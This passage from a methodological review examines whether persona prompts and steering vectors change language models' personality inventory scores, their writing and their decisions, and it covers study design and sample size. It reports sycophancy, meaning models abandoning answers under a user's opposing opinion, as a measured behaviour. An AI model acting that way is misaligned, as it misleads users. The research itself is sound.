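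The overlap between vectors affected the output less than these figures suggest. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, but steering toward nervousness at a coefficient of 2 raised the nervousness rating by 83.8 points and the carelessness rating by 15.4. In another test, Feng, Zhao and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector fixed and varied the "compassionate" one, which changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points. That is good evidence for one pair of traits, but little evidence about the pairs whose vectors overlap most.

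Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, removed the overlap between their trait directions by forcing them all to be orthogonal, but steering became much less effective. They then separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Zai and colleagues instead extracted a single direction for two traits at once. Combining the two traits' separate directions reproduced part of this joint direction, but a substantial part was missing.

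### When the vector carries the instruction

The *PERSONA* vectors come from the activations of a model prompted to behave in a certain way. Those activations may reflect the resulting writing style, the meaning of the requested trait, or just the presence of the instruction. Subtracting the activations for one group of prompts from those for the other keeps whatever differs between the groups. Adding the vector later could therefore act like repeating the instruction at a deeper layer, where someone reading the prompt would not see it.

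The remedy is to make the vector from text that neither requests nor names the trait. The first-person statements in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* partly do this, since the model receives them as answers to "Tell me about yourself" rather than as instructions. However, a language model wrote them after being prompted to portray, for example, a neurotic person, and some still describe the trait openly. A stricter version would use descriptions of specific behavior with no trait adjectives, as a careful persona prompt does. If that vector shifts the inventory score as much as one made from explicit instructions, the wording has little effect on the score.

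Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made some steering vectors without writing any descriptive text, by comparing a model's activations in situations where it would take more or less risk in a card game. They made others from instructions for the game, descriptions of people who take risks, and Big Five profiles that used words such as "outgoing" and "imaginative" but never mentioned risk.

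The study covered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered the BFI, scored for a profile typical of risk-takers, and a questionnaire about risky activities. Each also played the card game and a balloon-pumping game, in both of which a player can continue for a larger reward or stop before losing it. The researchers repeated everything with random vectors and divided each effect by the standard deviation of the random effects:

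standardised effect = (effect of trait vector − average effect of random vectors) ÷ standard deviation of random effects

They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5. The table gives the medians.

| Source of the vector | Effect on self-report | Effect on choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five profiles | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.9 on the BFI, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire | 6.2 |
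| The model's own choices | 1.8 | 42.1 |

Vectors made from descriptions passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of the 40 tests of choices. Raising the coefficient didn't change this pattern. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its choices in all 16 tests but left its self-report mostly within the range of the random vectors.

Steering changed the inventory score without a matching change in conduct, even though the tested prompt contained no instruction. This is evidence against treating a steered score as a sign of a general disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a model may represent descriptions and questionnaire items similarly even if they share no words. A vector made from descriptions would then mainly affect the answers to other descriptions.

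The results don't rule out a disposition. Human risk-taking also varies from one domain to another, so a generally bold character might not turn over more cards. The vectors from the model's own choices were narrow, keeping only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. They may have captured a habit in one game rather than a liking for risk, which would explain why the questionnaire answers didn't change. Only the game instructions changed both self-reports and choices. But when the researchers removed directions for surface features such as choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the instructions' effect on choices remained.

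### When the vector pushes an answer

A vector may also change scores by making certain answers more likely. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* derived vectors from statements and also from the model's "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement described it. Simple classifiers could perfectly separate the yes-or-no activations in every case, but could do so for the statement activations in only 0.6% of cases. The paper attributes the difference to the words "Yes" and "No", so a vector trained on these answers can represent agreement as much as the trait.

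The study then compared six kinds of vector by how often each produced the strongest shift, counting ties as wins. On the inventory, where the model had to choose a rating, the averaged yes-or-no vector won 28.6% of the comparisons and the statement vector won 47.3%. In written answers to open-ended questions, they won 1.2% and 89.5%. Testing on the inventory alone would have made the yes-or-no vector look far more useful than it was.

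The first control is reverse-keyed items, which reveal whether steering makes the model agree more with statements in general. The questionnaire that Zai and colleagues used controls poorly for this, because positively keyed items carry 70% of the weight, and one extra point on every rating adds 10 points to a score out of 100. In Qwen3-8B, the lowest and highest steered scores were less than 20 points apart for seven of the eight functions. A shift in agreement of less than two rating points could produce that gap, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether it did.

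Changing the answer symbols is a useful second check. If a vector only makes the digit 5 more likely, its effect on the score should disappear when the options become letters and reverse when 5 means strong disagreement. Testing negative coefficients doesn't rule out this kind of vector, because it would make 5 less likely when its sign changes. A score that rises smoothly with the coefficient doesn't rule it out either, because promoting a rating more strongly would also raise the score smoothly.

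### When the model starts to break down

Large steering coefficients damage the output. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports that Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish at coefficients above 0.4 or below -0.4. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B at high coefficients sometimes switched between English and Chinese, or gave reasons that didn't match its decision in the game.

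Inventory scores may not reveal this damage. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* allowed only the letters A to E as answers to inventory items, and Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer tokens. Either method returns a rating even if the model can no longer write a sentence. Suppose a model scores 4.2 on extraversion by default and a strong vector toward introversion makes it choose ratings at random. Its score will fall to about 3, which looks like successful steering.

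The researcher therefore needs to have the model write ordinary text at every coefficient and measure its quality. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* measured fluency with a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English, and stopped raising the coefficient when average fluency fell below 95% of the unsteered level or when more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of that level. Hoppe and colleagues plotted trait scores against perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, to show how much coherence was lost with each gain in the trait. Zai and colleagues discarded any condition in which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks. That limit is lenient, because a model can fill in a questionnaire without making sense of it.

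Steering with random vectors shows how much disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction changes a score. The random vectors should have the same length as the trait vector and be added at the same layers with the same coefficients. In an invented example, if random vectors change extraversion by 0.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a shift of 1.5 points from the trait vector is seven standard deviations above the random mean. The random vectors should also go through the same search for settings as the trait vector. Zai and colleagues searched for the layer and strengths that produced the widest range of scores, and the best of many settings will show some effect even for a meaningless vector.

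However, most random directions don't correspond to anything the model represents, so they may disrupt it less than any meaningful vector would. A vector for an unrelated attribute, such as formal writing, is a stricter control, like the irrelevant persona in a prompting study.

### Whether prompts and vectors agree

Prompts and vectors are about equally effective at changing what models write. The table shows how strongly models expressed requested traits in answers to open-ended questions. Scores are out of 10 and combine the high and low versions of each trait. "Prompt" is the P² method of Jiang and colleagues.

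| Study and model | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA*, Llama 3 8B | 9.43 | 9.60 |
| *Psychological Steering*, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| *Psychological Steering*, Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| *Psychological Steering*, Gemma 3 27B | 9.0 | 7.5 |

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, vectors beat prompts in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either one alone in 13. A search through every layer and many coefficients gave the vectors an advantage. The combined result seems to conflict with the finding that a character description cancelled steering in Llama 3.3 70B. One difference is that, in the combined method, the vector pushed in the same direction as the prompt and acted on every word the model wrote. The Llama study added its vector only at the last token of the input, and tested steering an extraverted character in both directions.

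A prompt and a steering vector can produce similar average scores from different answers, so a researcher should compare their effects on each item and on the untargeted traits.

Even close agreement is weak evidence if the vector came from the prompts. Suppose that, at the chosen layer, a high-trait prompt moves the average activation from *d* to *d* + *p*, and a low-trait prompt moves it to *d* − *p*. The trait vector is the difference:

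*v* = (*d* + *p*) − (*d* − *p*) = 2*p*

Adding half of this vector to the unprompted model's activation gives *d* + *p*, the same activation the high-trait prompt produces. In this simplified picture, the steered and prompted models must therefore give similar answers. Their agreement shows that one vector captures most of what the prompt did at that layer. It isn't independent evidence that the inventory measures a trait, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios would overstate the support for that claim. Agreement would be more informative if the vector came from descriptions of behavior written by someone who had seen neither the persona prompt nor the inventory.

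Sun and Zhang examined the relation between prompts and vectors directly. They made a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B by having the model respond to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. The model then played six economic games, and they took three measurements of each response:

- GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic the response was, from 0 to 100.
- The projection onto the vector, which is the dot product of the response's average activation and the vector, showed how far the model's internal state lay in the altruistic direction.
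- The decision itself, such as the number of dollars given away, showed what the model did.

They first used only prompts. Altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections onto the vector. Selfish instructions left both about the same as with no instruction. Either the model was already selfish by default, or selfishness doesn't lie opposite altruism in its activations. In the second case, the derivation above would fail for the low end of the trait.

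They then removed the instructions and added the vector. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $100, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55 at a coefficient of 3. The measures didn't always change together. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, the altruism rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only 50%. With a vector for forgiveness, the model sounded more forgiving in trust games but trusted the other player with less money.

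An inventory could be added to this design as a fourth measurement. It could show whether self-report changes with the rating, the projection or the decision when a prompt induces the trait, and whether the same measures change together under steering. One weakness of the design is that GPT-4.1-mini both selected the responses that defined the vector and rated the results. Using a different judge, or human raters, would avoid this circularity.

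### Models that learn a trait from conduct

Fine-tuning lets researchers leave the trait's name out of both the induction and the test. For example, they can train a model on thousands of choices between a safe payment and a gamble, where the example answer is always the gamble and no text calls it bold or risky. They then ask the model in a new conversation how it feels about taking risks. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied self-descriptions after this kind of training and concluded that language models "are aware of their learned behaviors". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) studies the same subject.

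A matching self-report would be hard to attribute to an instruction, because the training examples show only behavior and the test prompt is a neutral question. To report that it likes risk, the model has to connect a pattern in its own choices with a description it was never given. The disposition explanation predicts this connection. Instruction-following could explain it only if training had produced something inside the model that works like an instruction.

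The high ratings could still have simpler causes. If the gamble was always the second option or the larger number, the model may have learned to prefer that position or larger numbers, which would also produce high ratings. Training a second model to choose the safe payment in the same format, with the positions mixed, would control for this. The researchers should also ask the model how other people feel about risk. If it now describes everyone as a gambler, the training has changed its picture of people in general, and the self-report is weak evidence about the model itself. They also have to keep the model's earlier choices out of the conversation, because otherwise it could just describe the choices it reads there.

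There is related evidence that a model's self-descriptions can change with its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did, and it adjusted its predictions when its behaviour changed. However, these models were trained to predict their own behaviour, and models in persona studies normally aren't.

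The closest steering counterpart to fine-tuning is the set of vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues made from models' own choices, which barely changed the models' self-reports. Fine-tuning may have more effect because it changes weights throughout the network, while a vector adds the same change wherever researchers apply it. The effect may also depend on how varied the behavior is, since a model is unlikely to associate its choices in one card game with a general trait.

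Researchers could do the same for the Big Five by fine-tuning models on dialogues like those of Li and colleagues, with no trait words in the dialogues or the test instructions. That would show whether training on behavior alone changes the models' self-reports.

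## Comparing the score with measures outside the inventory

An inventory score comes from the model's ratings of statements, whether a prompt or a steering vector induced the persona. To find out how much the persona affects the model's other behavior, a researcher has to compare the score with a measure of that behavior. Measures close to the persona prompt only require the model to express the requested trait, while more distant ones require it to infer that the trait is relevant.

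| Outside measure | What the model does | What agreement with the score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text rated for the trait | Writes posts or holds a conversation in character | The persona affects open-ended writing as well as ratings |
| Answers to realistic user queries | Responds to everyday questions that do not mention the trait | The persona matters where nobody has asked for a display of it |
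| Choices in tasks | Turns over cards, or keeps or changes an answer | The persona changes what the model decides, not just how it sounds |

### Social media posts written in character

The best evidence in favour of inventory scores comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who worried that they were validating questionnaires against other questionnaires. They had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts under the 2,250 single-trait prompts from their nine-level experiment. The program Apply Magic Sauce then estimated Big Five scores from the text of the posts. These estimates correlated with the inventory scores from the same prompts at 0.67 on average. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.38 for people, and all four models exceeded it.

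The researchers also compared the text ratings with the target levels directly. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
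| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Of the four models, Flan-PaLM 540B had the largest average shift on the inventory, but its posts matched the target levels least closely on every trait. Mixtral had the smallest shift, and its posts matched the target levels nearly as closely as GPT-4o's did. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are a reason not to choose a model for a writing task by its inventory shift alone.

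However, the same trait prompts produced both the scores and the posts, so a model could have matched each to the requested level. If the target level were the only thing the two measures had in common, their correlation would be roughly

expected correlation = correlation of score with level × correlation of text rating with level

For GPT-4o's extraversion prompts, this gives 0.98 × 0.83, or about 0.81. A researcher could check whether the observed correlation on the same 450 prompts is higher. The published average of 0.67 isn't suitable for this comparison because it pools the prompts for all five traits. A stricter check compares only prompts with the same target level, which differ only in their biographies. If the biographies that raise the inventory score also make the posts more extraverted, the requested level doesn't fully explain the correlation between the two measures.

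The comparison with people may also make the models look better than they should, because correlations rise when respondents differ more. Suppose both measures have equal error, and the trait has a variance of 1 in people. A correlation of 0.38 then implies an error variance of about 1.63. With the same errors, a trait variance of 3.3 would produce a correlation of 0.67. Prompts that range from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative" create a wide spread, but only a fifth of the prompts targeted any one trait, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

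The experiment still rules out some explanations of the inventory score. A preference for the digit 5, or a habit of agreeing with statements, would not make a model's posts sound extraverted. The persona clearly affected free writing, which may be all that matters to someone who wants posts in character. The most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's highly neurotic posts included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous", so the agreement may depend partly on a few obvious words. Removing every sentence that repeats a prompt adjective or its root, then rating the posts again, would show whether the posts still convey the trait through what they describe.

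### Ratings by people who talked to the chatbot

Human judges can replace the rating program. For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. Each prompt gave the chatbot one of five jobs and described it with five adjectives from the list of Serapio-García and colleagues. The five adjectives were all for the same end, high or low, of one trait, and each was strengthened with "extremely". Five hundred participants each completed a task with one chatbot, then rated its personality on a 15-item inventory. The table shows, on a five-point scale, how much higher participants rated the target trait in chatbots prompted to be high on it than in those prompted to be low.

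| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.63 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 1.14 | –0.04 | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Each figure compares only ten chatbots with ten others, so the small differences may be noise. Participants noticed agreeableness in every task. They noticed conscientiousness when the chatbot planned a trip, but not when it comforted someone or explained a topic, perhaps because it had little to organise in those conversations.

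The chatbots also answered three inventories themselves. Their scores for the same trait correlated at 0.85 on average across the inventories. The correlation between their scores and the participants' ratings was lower, at 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for the other four traits. Zou and colleagues conclude that self-report is a poor guide to how people perceive a chatbot.

Part of the shortfall may come from the judges, since only one person rated each chatbot. Unreliable measures lower a correlation in a predictable way:

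observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of rating)

Suppose self-report has a reliability of 0.9 and a single judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.54. Having several people talk to each chatbot and averaging their ratings would reduce this gap. It would also show how much judges of the same chatbot disagree, which limits how well any inventory could predict their ratings.

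### One persona measured in three ways

A researcher can also combine several measures of one persona. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had four models answer in three formats:

- 18 inventory items
- 30 everyday situations with a fixed set of possible actions, each worth a set number of points
- 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, which a separate model scored

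All three formats covered the same six facets, including assertiveness, respectfulness and productiveness. The personas included 75 fictional characters and public figures from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities. The other 200 were anonymous users from two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The table shows the correlation between the inventory scores and the scores from each of the other two formats, averaged over the facets.

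| Source of the personas | Situations | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Personality Database | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| LMSYS | 0.69 | 0.59 |

A general tendency to give high or low scores can't easily explain this agreement. In 63% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the source, a facet's scores in different formats agreed more with each other than with scores for other facets. Each persona's behaviour also fitted its own self-report better than it fitted any other persona's. But the absolute scores agreed less well than one would expect from the correlations, especially on the open questions, where scores were compressed or shifted.

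Zhang and colleagues' most useful comparison for a persona study is between different ways of describing the Personality Database personas in the prompt. When the prompt stated a persona's traits, the profile of six self-reported scores correlated at 0.92 with the profiles from the other formats. When the prompt contained only the persona's raw dialogue, the correlation was 0.74. So models can build a fairly consistent character from text that doesn't name the character's traits, which simple adjective matching can't explain.

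Consistent profiles can still misrepresent the character. Agreement with the website's votes was 0.84 to 0.91 across models when the prompt stated the traits, but 0.47 to 0.55 when it gave raw dialogue. The votes are a rough standard, but the drop is large. A model that misreads a character as assertive can rate itself as assertive, choose assertive actions and describe assertive conduct. Since one model produced all three profiles from the same persona text, their agreement shows that the model interprets the persona consistently, but not whether it would keep to that interpretation in tasks that aren't about the persona.

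### Answers to real users' queries

Studying how models answer everyday requests comes closer to such a test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of the study of demographic personas described in the opening section, measured which answers models were likely to give to 104 real queries, from requests for brainstorming to family dilemmas. Each query had five candidate responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar such responses were to their own thinking and had completed short inventories of personality and values. The researchers linked a response to a trait if its ratings correlated with that trait more strongly than 0.3.

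A model's score for a trait is the average log-probability it assigns to the responses linked to that trait. The model never rates itself, and the links come from human data rather than the wording, so the trait is hard to identify. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given trait, the models' average F1 score was 0.84 for the BFI but about 0.10 for the queries and responses.

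When eight open models answered two versions of the BFI without personas, their scores ranked the five traits similarly on both, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking from response probabilities correlated at only 0.26 with the longer version and 0.11 with the shorter one. These correlations are unstable because there are only five traits to rank, and those for the longer version ranged from –0.50 to 0.90 across models.

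The persona experiment covered seven of the models and ten personal values, such as benevolence and power. The personas were demographic, such as a man, someone over 80 or a right-wing voter. The researchers compared each persona's shifts with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. On a 40-item values questionnaire, 62 of 80 average shifts went in the same direction as the human differences. For response probabilities, 40 of 80 did, the number expected by chance. The questionnaires also exaggerated the differences, with shifts of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 between groups of people.

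These results support the instruction-following explanation for demographic personas, but they don't establish whether it holds for prompts that set a trait level. The human differences were also small, so even a faithful persona would have shown only small differences. The experiment tested values, not the Big Five.

The scoring method could also hide a real shift in a trait. By the published description, a response counts toward a trait if its correlation with the trait exceeds 0.3 in either direction, and the formula then averages all such responses without changing any signs. Any responses typical of people low in the trait would therefore raise the score when they should lower it. The researchers may have handled these cases separately, but anyone reusing the method should check.

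Adapting it to trait levels is straightforward. For each response linked to the trait, the researcher calculates

shift = log P(response | query, high persona) – log P(response | query, low persona)

and reverses the sign for responses typical of people low in the trait. In an invented example, a response has a log-probability of –42 under the extraverted persona and –45 under the introverted one. The shift is 3, so the response is about 20 times as likely from the extravert. Using the same response under both personas removes the effect of its length. Personas also change style, however, and an extraverted persona may make every informal response more likely. Responses with no link to extraversion would show how large that effect is.

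### Whether a persona effect carries over to new questions

A persona may affect one set of questions and not another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied 57 persona attributes, including age, values and attitudes to risk. A model read a short persona statement and chose between two answers. They then changed one attribute and measured the effect on the choice:

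effect = log odds of answer A with one value of the attribute – log odds of answer A with another

If a risk-tolerant persona chooses A with probability 0.70 and a cautious one with probability 0.40 (invented figures), the effect is the difference in log-odds, 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25.

The study compared seven small base models with their further-trained versions. Multiplying every effect in the base model by a single number predicted roughly 62% to 79% of the squared size of the trained model's effects on held-out questions. Using separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question improved the prediction by at most 3.1 percentage points. Each prediction started from the base model's effect on the same held-out question, so the results show that training changes persona effects in a regular way, but not that a persona's effect on old questions reveals its effect on new ones.

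Zhou and colleagues also reworded the prompts. In all six pairs of models tested, the multipliers from the original wording then predicted effects less well than newly fitted ones. Changing only the examples in the prompt often didn't make the predictions worse. When they inserted a trait statement into a full character profile, or replaced one field of the profile, the effect in base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of its size in a short prompt. Effects that small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, but a researcher who tests "extremely cautious" on its own still can't assume that the phrase will have the same effect in a two-page description of a retired engineer.

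In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas predicted American survey answers less accurately. That version had always received further training, so its responsiveness may not be why it did worse. Adjusting the models' confidence nearly eliminated this disadvantage, but it can't change which group a model predicts will agree more. On a separate set of surveys, the models got the direction of group differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

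### Choices under social pressure and in a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues tested whether personas changed decisions. The 12 models given the agreeable and self-regulated personas also did a task for each trait that research on humans suggests the trait should affect. For agreeableness, the models answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing the answer counted as sycophancy. For self-regulation, they played the Columbia Card Task, choosing how many of 32 cards to turn over when most bring a gain and some a loss.

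The table lists their regression coefficients for the self-reports beside those for the decisions. Each regression uses a score to predict whether the model had a persona.

| Persona | Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | –0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | –0.14 to 0.20 |

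A coefficient of 4 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplies the odds of a persona by about 55, whereas a coefficient of 0.32 multiplies them by only 1.4. Self-reports therefore predicted the persona strongly and decisions hardly predicted it, although sycophancy was statistically significant for at least one way of writing the persona.

This is the most direct evidence that a trait persona can move an inventory score without a matching change in conduct. Several features of the experiment limit what it shows:

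- The coefficients measure how well a score reveals the persona, not how much the persona changed behaviour, and the behavioural regressions used one score instead of six.
- The researchers compared the personas only with the models' default. Instruction-tuned models are already agreeable, and a disagreeable persona would have created a larger contrast.
- They chose these two tasks because the results without personas had been the most counterintuitive. A persona had less chance of showing an effect there than on tasks chosen for a strong link to the trait.

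A researcher repeating the experiment could also report average sycophancy under agreeable, default and disagreeable personas, which would be easier to interpret than the coefficients.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by much the same team, responds to the earlier result by noting that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Psychologists predict an act better when they ask about that act. The theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act mainly from the person's intention to perform it, reaches a correlation of about 0.47. The team therefore gave 11 models items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

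It compared these answers with behaviour in four tasks. These were the card game, the sycophancy test, a test of honesty based on how the model's confidence in its answers held up on review, and a test of implicit bias based on how the model paired social groups with good or bad words. For most of the study, the models had no induced persona, and the variation came from temperature, random seeds and system prompts. A further condition used 30 character descriptions. The table shows the correlations.

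| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | –0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | –0.59 | –0.66 | –0.63 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. Leaving that task out is defensible because people's stated intentions don't predict implicit bias well either, but readers should see both figures. Big Five scores were almost unrelated to behaviour under the same conditions, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the three tasks other than implicit bias.

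The results for separate conversations are more important for a claim about dispositions. Models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their actual sycophancy in the two settings was unrelated (–0.02). The questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict, because they presented a policy that models tended to adopt without being told to. A high correlation within one conversation can therefore come from the questionnaire acting as an instruction.

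Character descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. They didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and they weakened the link on honesty. A stable self-report is therefore not enough to predict behaviour. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive link across conversations with and without the characters. The characters had no assigned trait levels, so the study doesn't show whether a prompt for extreme agreeableness would do better.

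### Why a null result may say little

Suppose an extraverted persona raises the inventory score by 3 points but doesn't change how many cards the model turns over. The persona may have no influence on decisions. But extraversion may also have little to do with this card game, the model may always turn over the same number of cards, or the study may have been too small to detect a change.

The likelihood ratio introduced earlier makes the difference clear. For a badly chosen task, the probability of a shift might be 0.3 under the disposition explanation and 0.2 under the instruction-following explanation. If no shift appears, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, and the ratio is 0.875, so a reader should hardly change their mind. For a well-chosen task, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the same null result gives 0.1 to 0.8, or 8 to 1 against a disposition. (All these figures are invented.)

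The weak link between traits and acts in people is a better excuse for some null results than for others. If a trait correlates with an act at *r*, a simple linear prediction is

expected shift in the act = *r* × shift in the trait

with both shifts in human standard deviations. Two people who differ by one standard deviation in extraversion should differ by only 0.2 on an act that correlates with it at 0.20. But if high and low personas are 4 standard deviations apart, the expected difference is 0.8, which is hard to miss. The formula assumes that the human correlation reflects an effect of the trait and that the effect continues in a straight line to the extremes. Even if it holds only roughly, a study that induces extreme traits can't dismiss every null result by pointing to the correlation of 0.20.

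### Choosing tasks and sample sizes in advance

A task for testing a persona should pass several checks before the main experiment:

1. **A known link to the trait.** Human studies should give the direction and approximate size of the relation. Where they disagree, the task can't count for or against the persona.
2. **Little resemblance to the prompt.** The task should not name the trait or use its adjectives. A separate model can try to guess which trait the task measures, as in the recognition test of Song and colleagues.
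3. **Room to move.** The unprompted model should not already be at one end of the scale, or give the same answer every time.
4. **Sensitivity to direct instructions.** Telling the model to take more risks should change its choices. If it doesn't, the task can't detect a persona either.
5. **An opportunity to show the trait.** The chatbots of Zou and colleagues could show conscientiousness in planning a trip but apparently not in offering comfort.

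Using several tasks is better than searching for a perfect one, because a broad trait should show more clearly in an average of many acts. If each act correlates with the trait at *r*, and the acts correlate with one another at *c*, the average of *k* acts correlates with the trait at

*r* × √(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* – 1) × *c*))

With *r* = 0.20, *c* = 0.10 and ten acts, the correlation is 0.46. That is about as good as asking people for their intentions, and it doesn't require a question that could influence the model. The researcher has to choose all ten acts beforehand and report all of them.

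The sample size depends on the smallest relation worth detecting. For a correlation, the number of independent personas that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level is about

*n* = (2.8 ÷ atanh(*r*))² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on most calculators.

| Correlation to detect | Independent personas needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 783 |
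| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.47 | 33 |

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* had about 54 runs for each model and measure in its main condition. That is enough to detect a correlation of 0.40 in one model, but a true correlation of 0.20 would reach significance only about 30% of the time. Pooling 11 models gave more precise estimates. For the correlation between neuroticism and risk-taking in the card game, the pooled interval ran from –0.10 to 0.15, which excludes 0.20, at best the typical correlation in people. This result applies only to models without induced traits, whose neuroticism may hardly have varied from run to run.

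Comparing high personas with low ones takes fewer runs if the expected difference is large. Each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² independent personas, where *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.8 requires 25 personas per group, and 0.2 requires 392.

These numbers refer to independent personas, and repeated runs of one persona don't count in full. If *m* is the number of runs per persona and ICC is the correlation between runs of the same persona, then

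effective sample size = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* – 1) × ICC)

Running 50 biographies 20 times each produces 1,000 runs, but with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, they give about as much information as 95 independent runs. Writing more biographies is usually a better use of the budget than rerunning the same ones.

The researcher should also decide in advance what would count as no effect. A result that isn't significant could mean that the persona has no effect or that the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval distinguishes the two. If the smallest difference of interest is 0.3 standard deviations, an interval from –0.05 to 0.12 is good evidence that the persona makes no important difference to that task, while an interval from –0.2 to 0.7 is too wide to tell.
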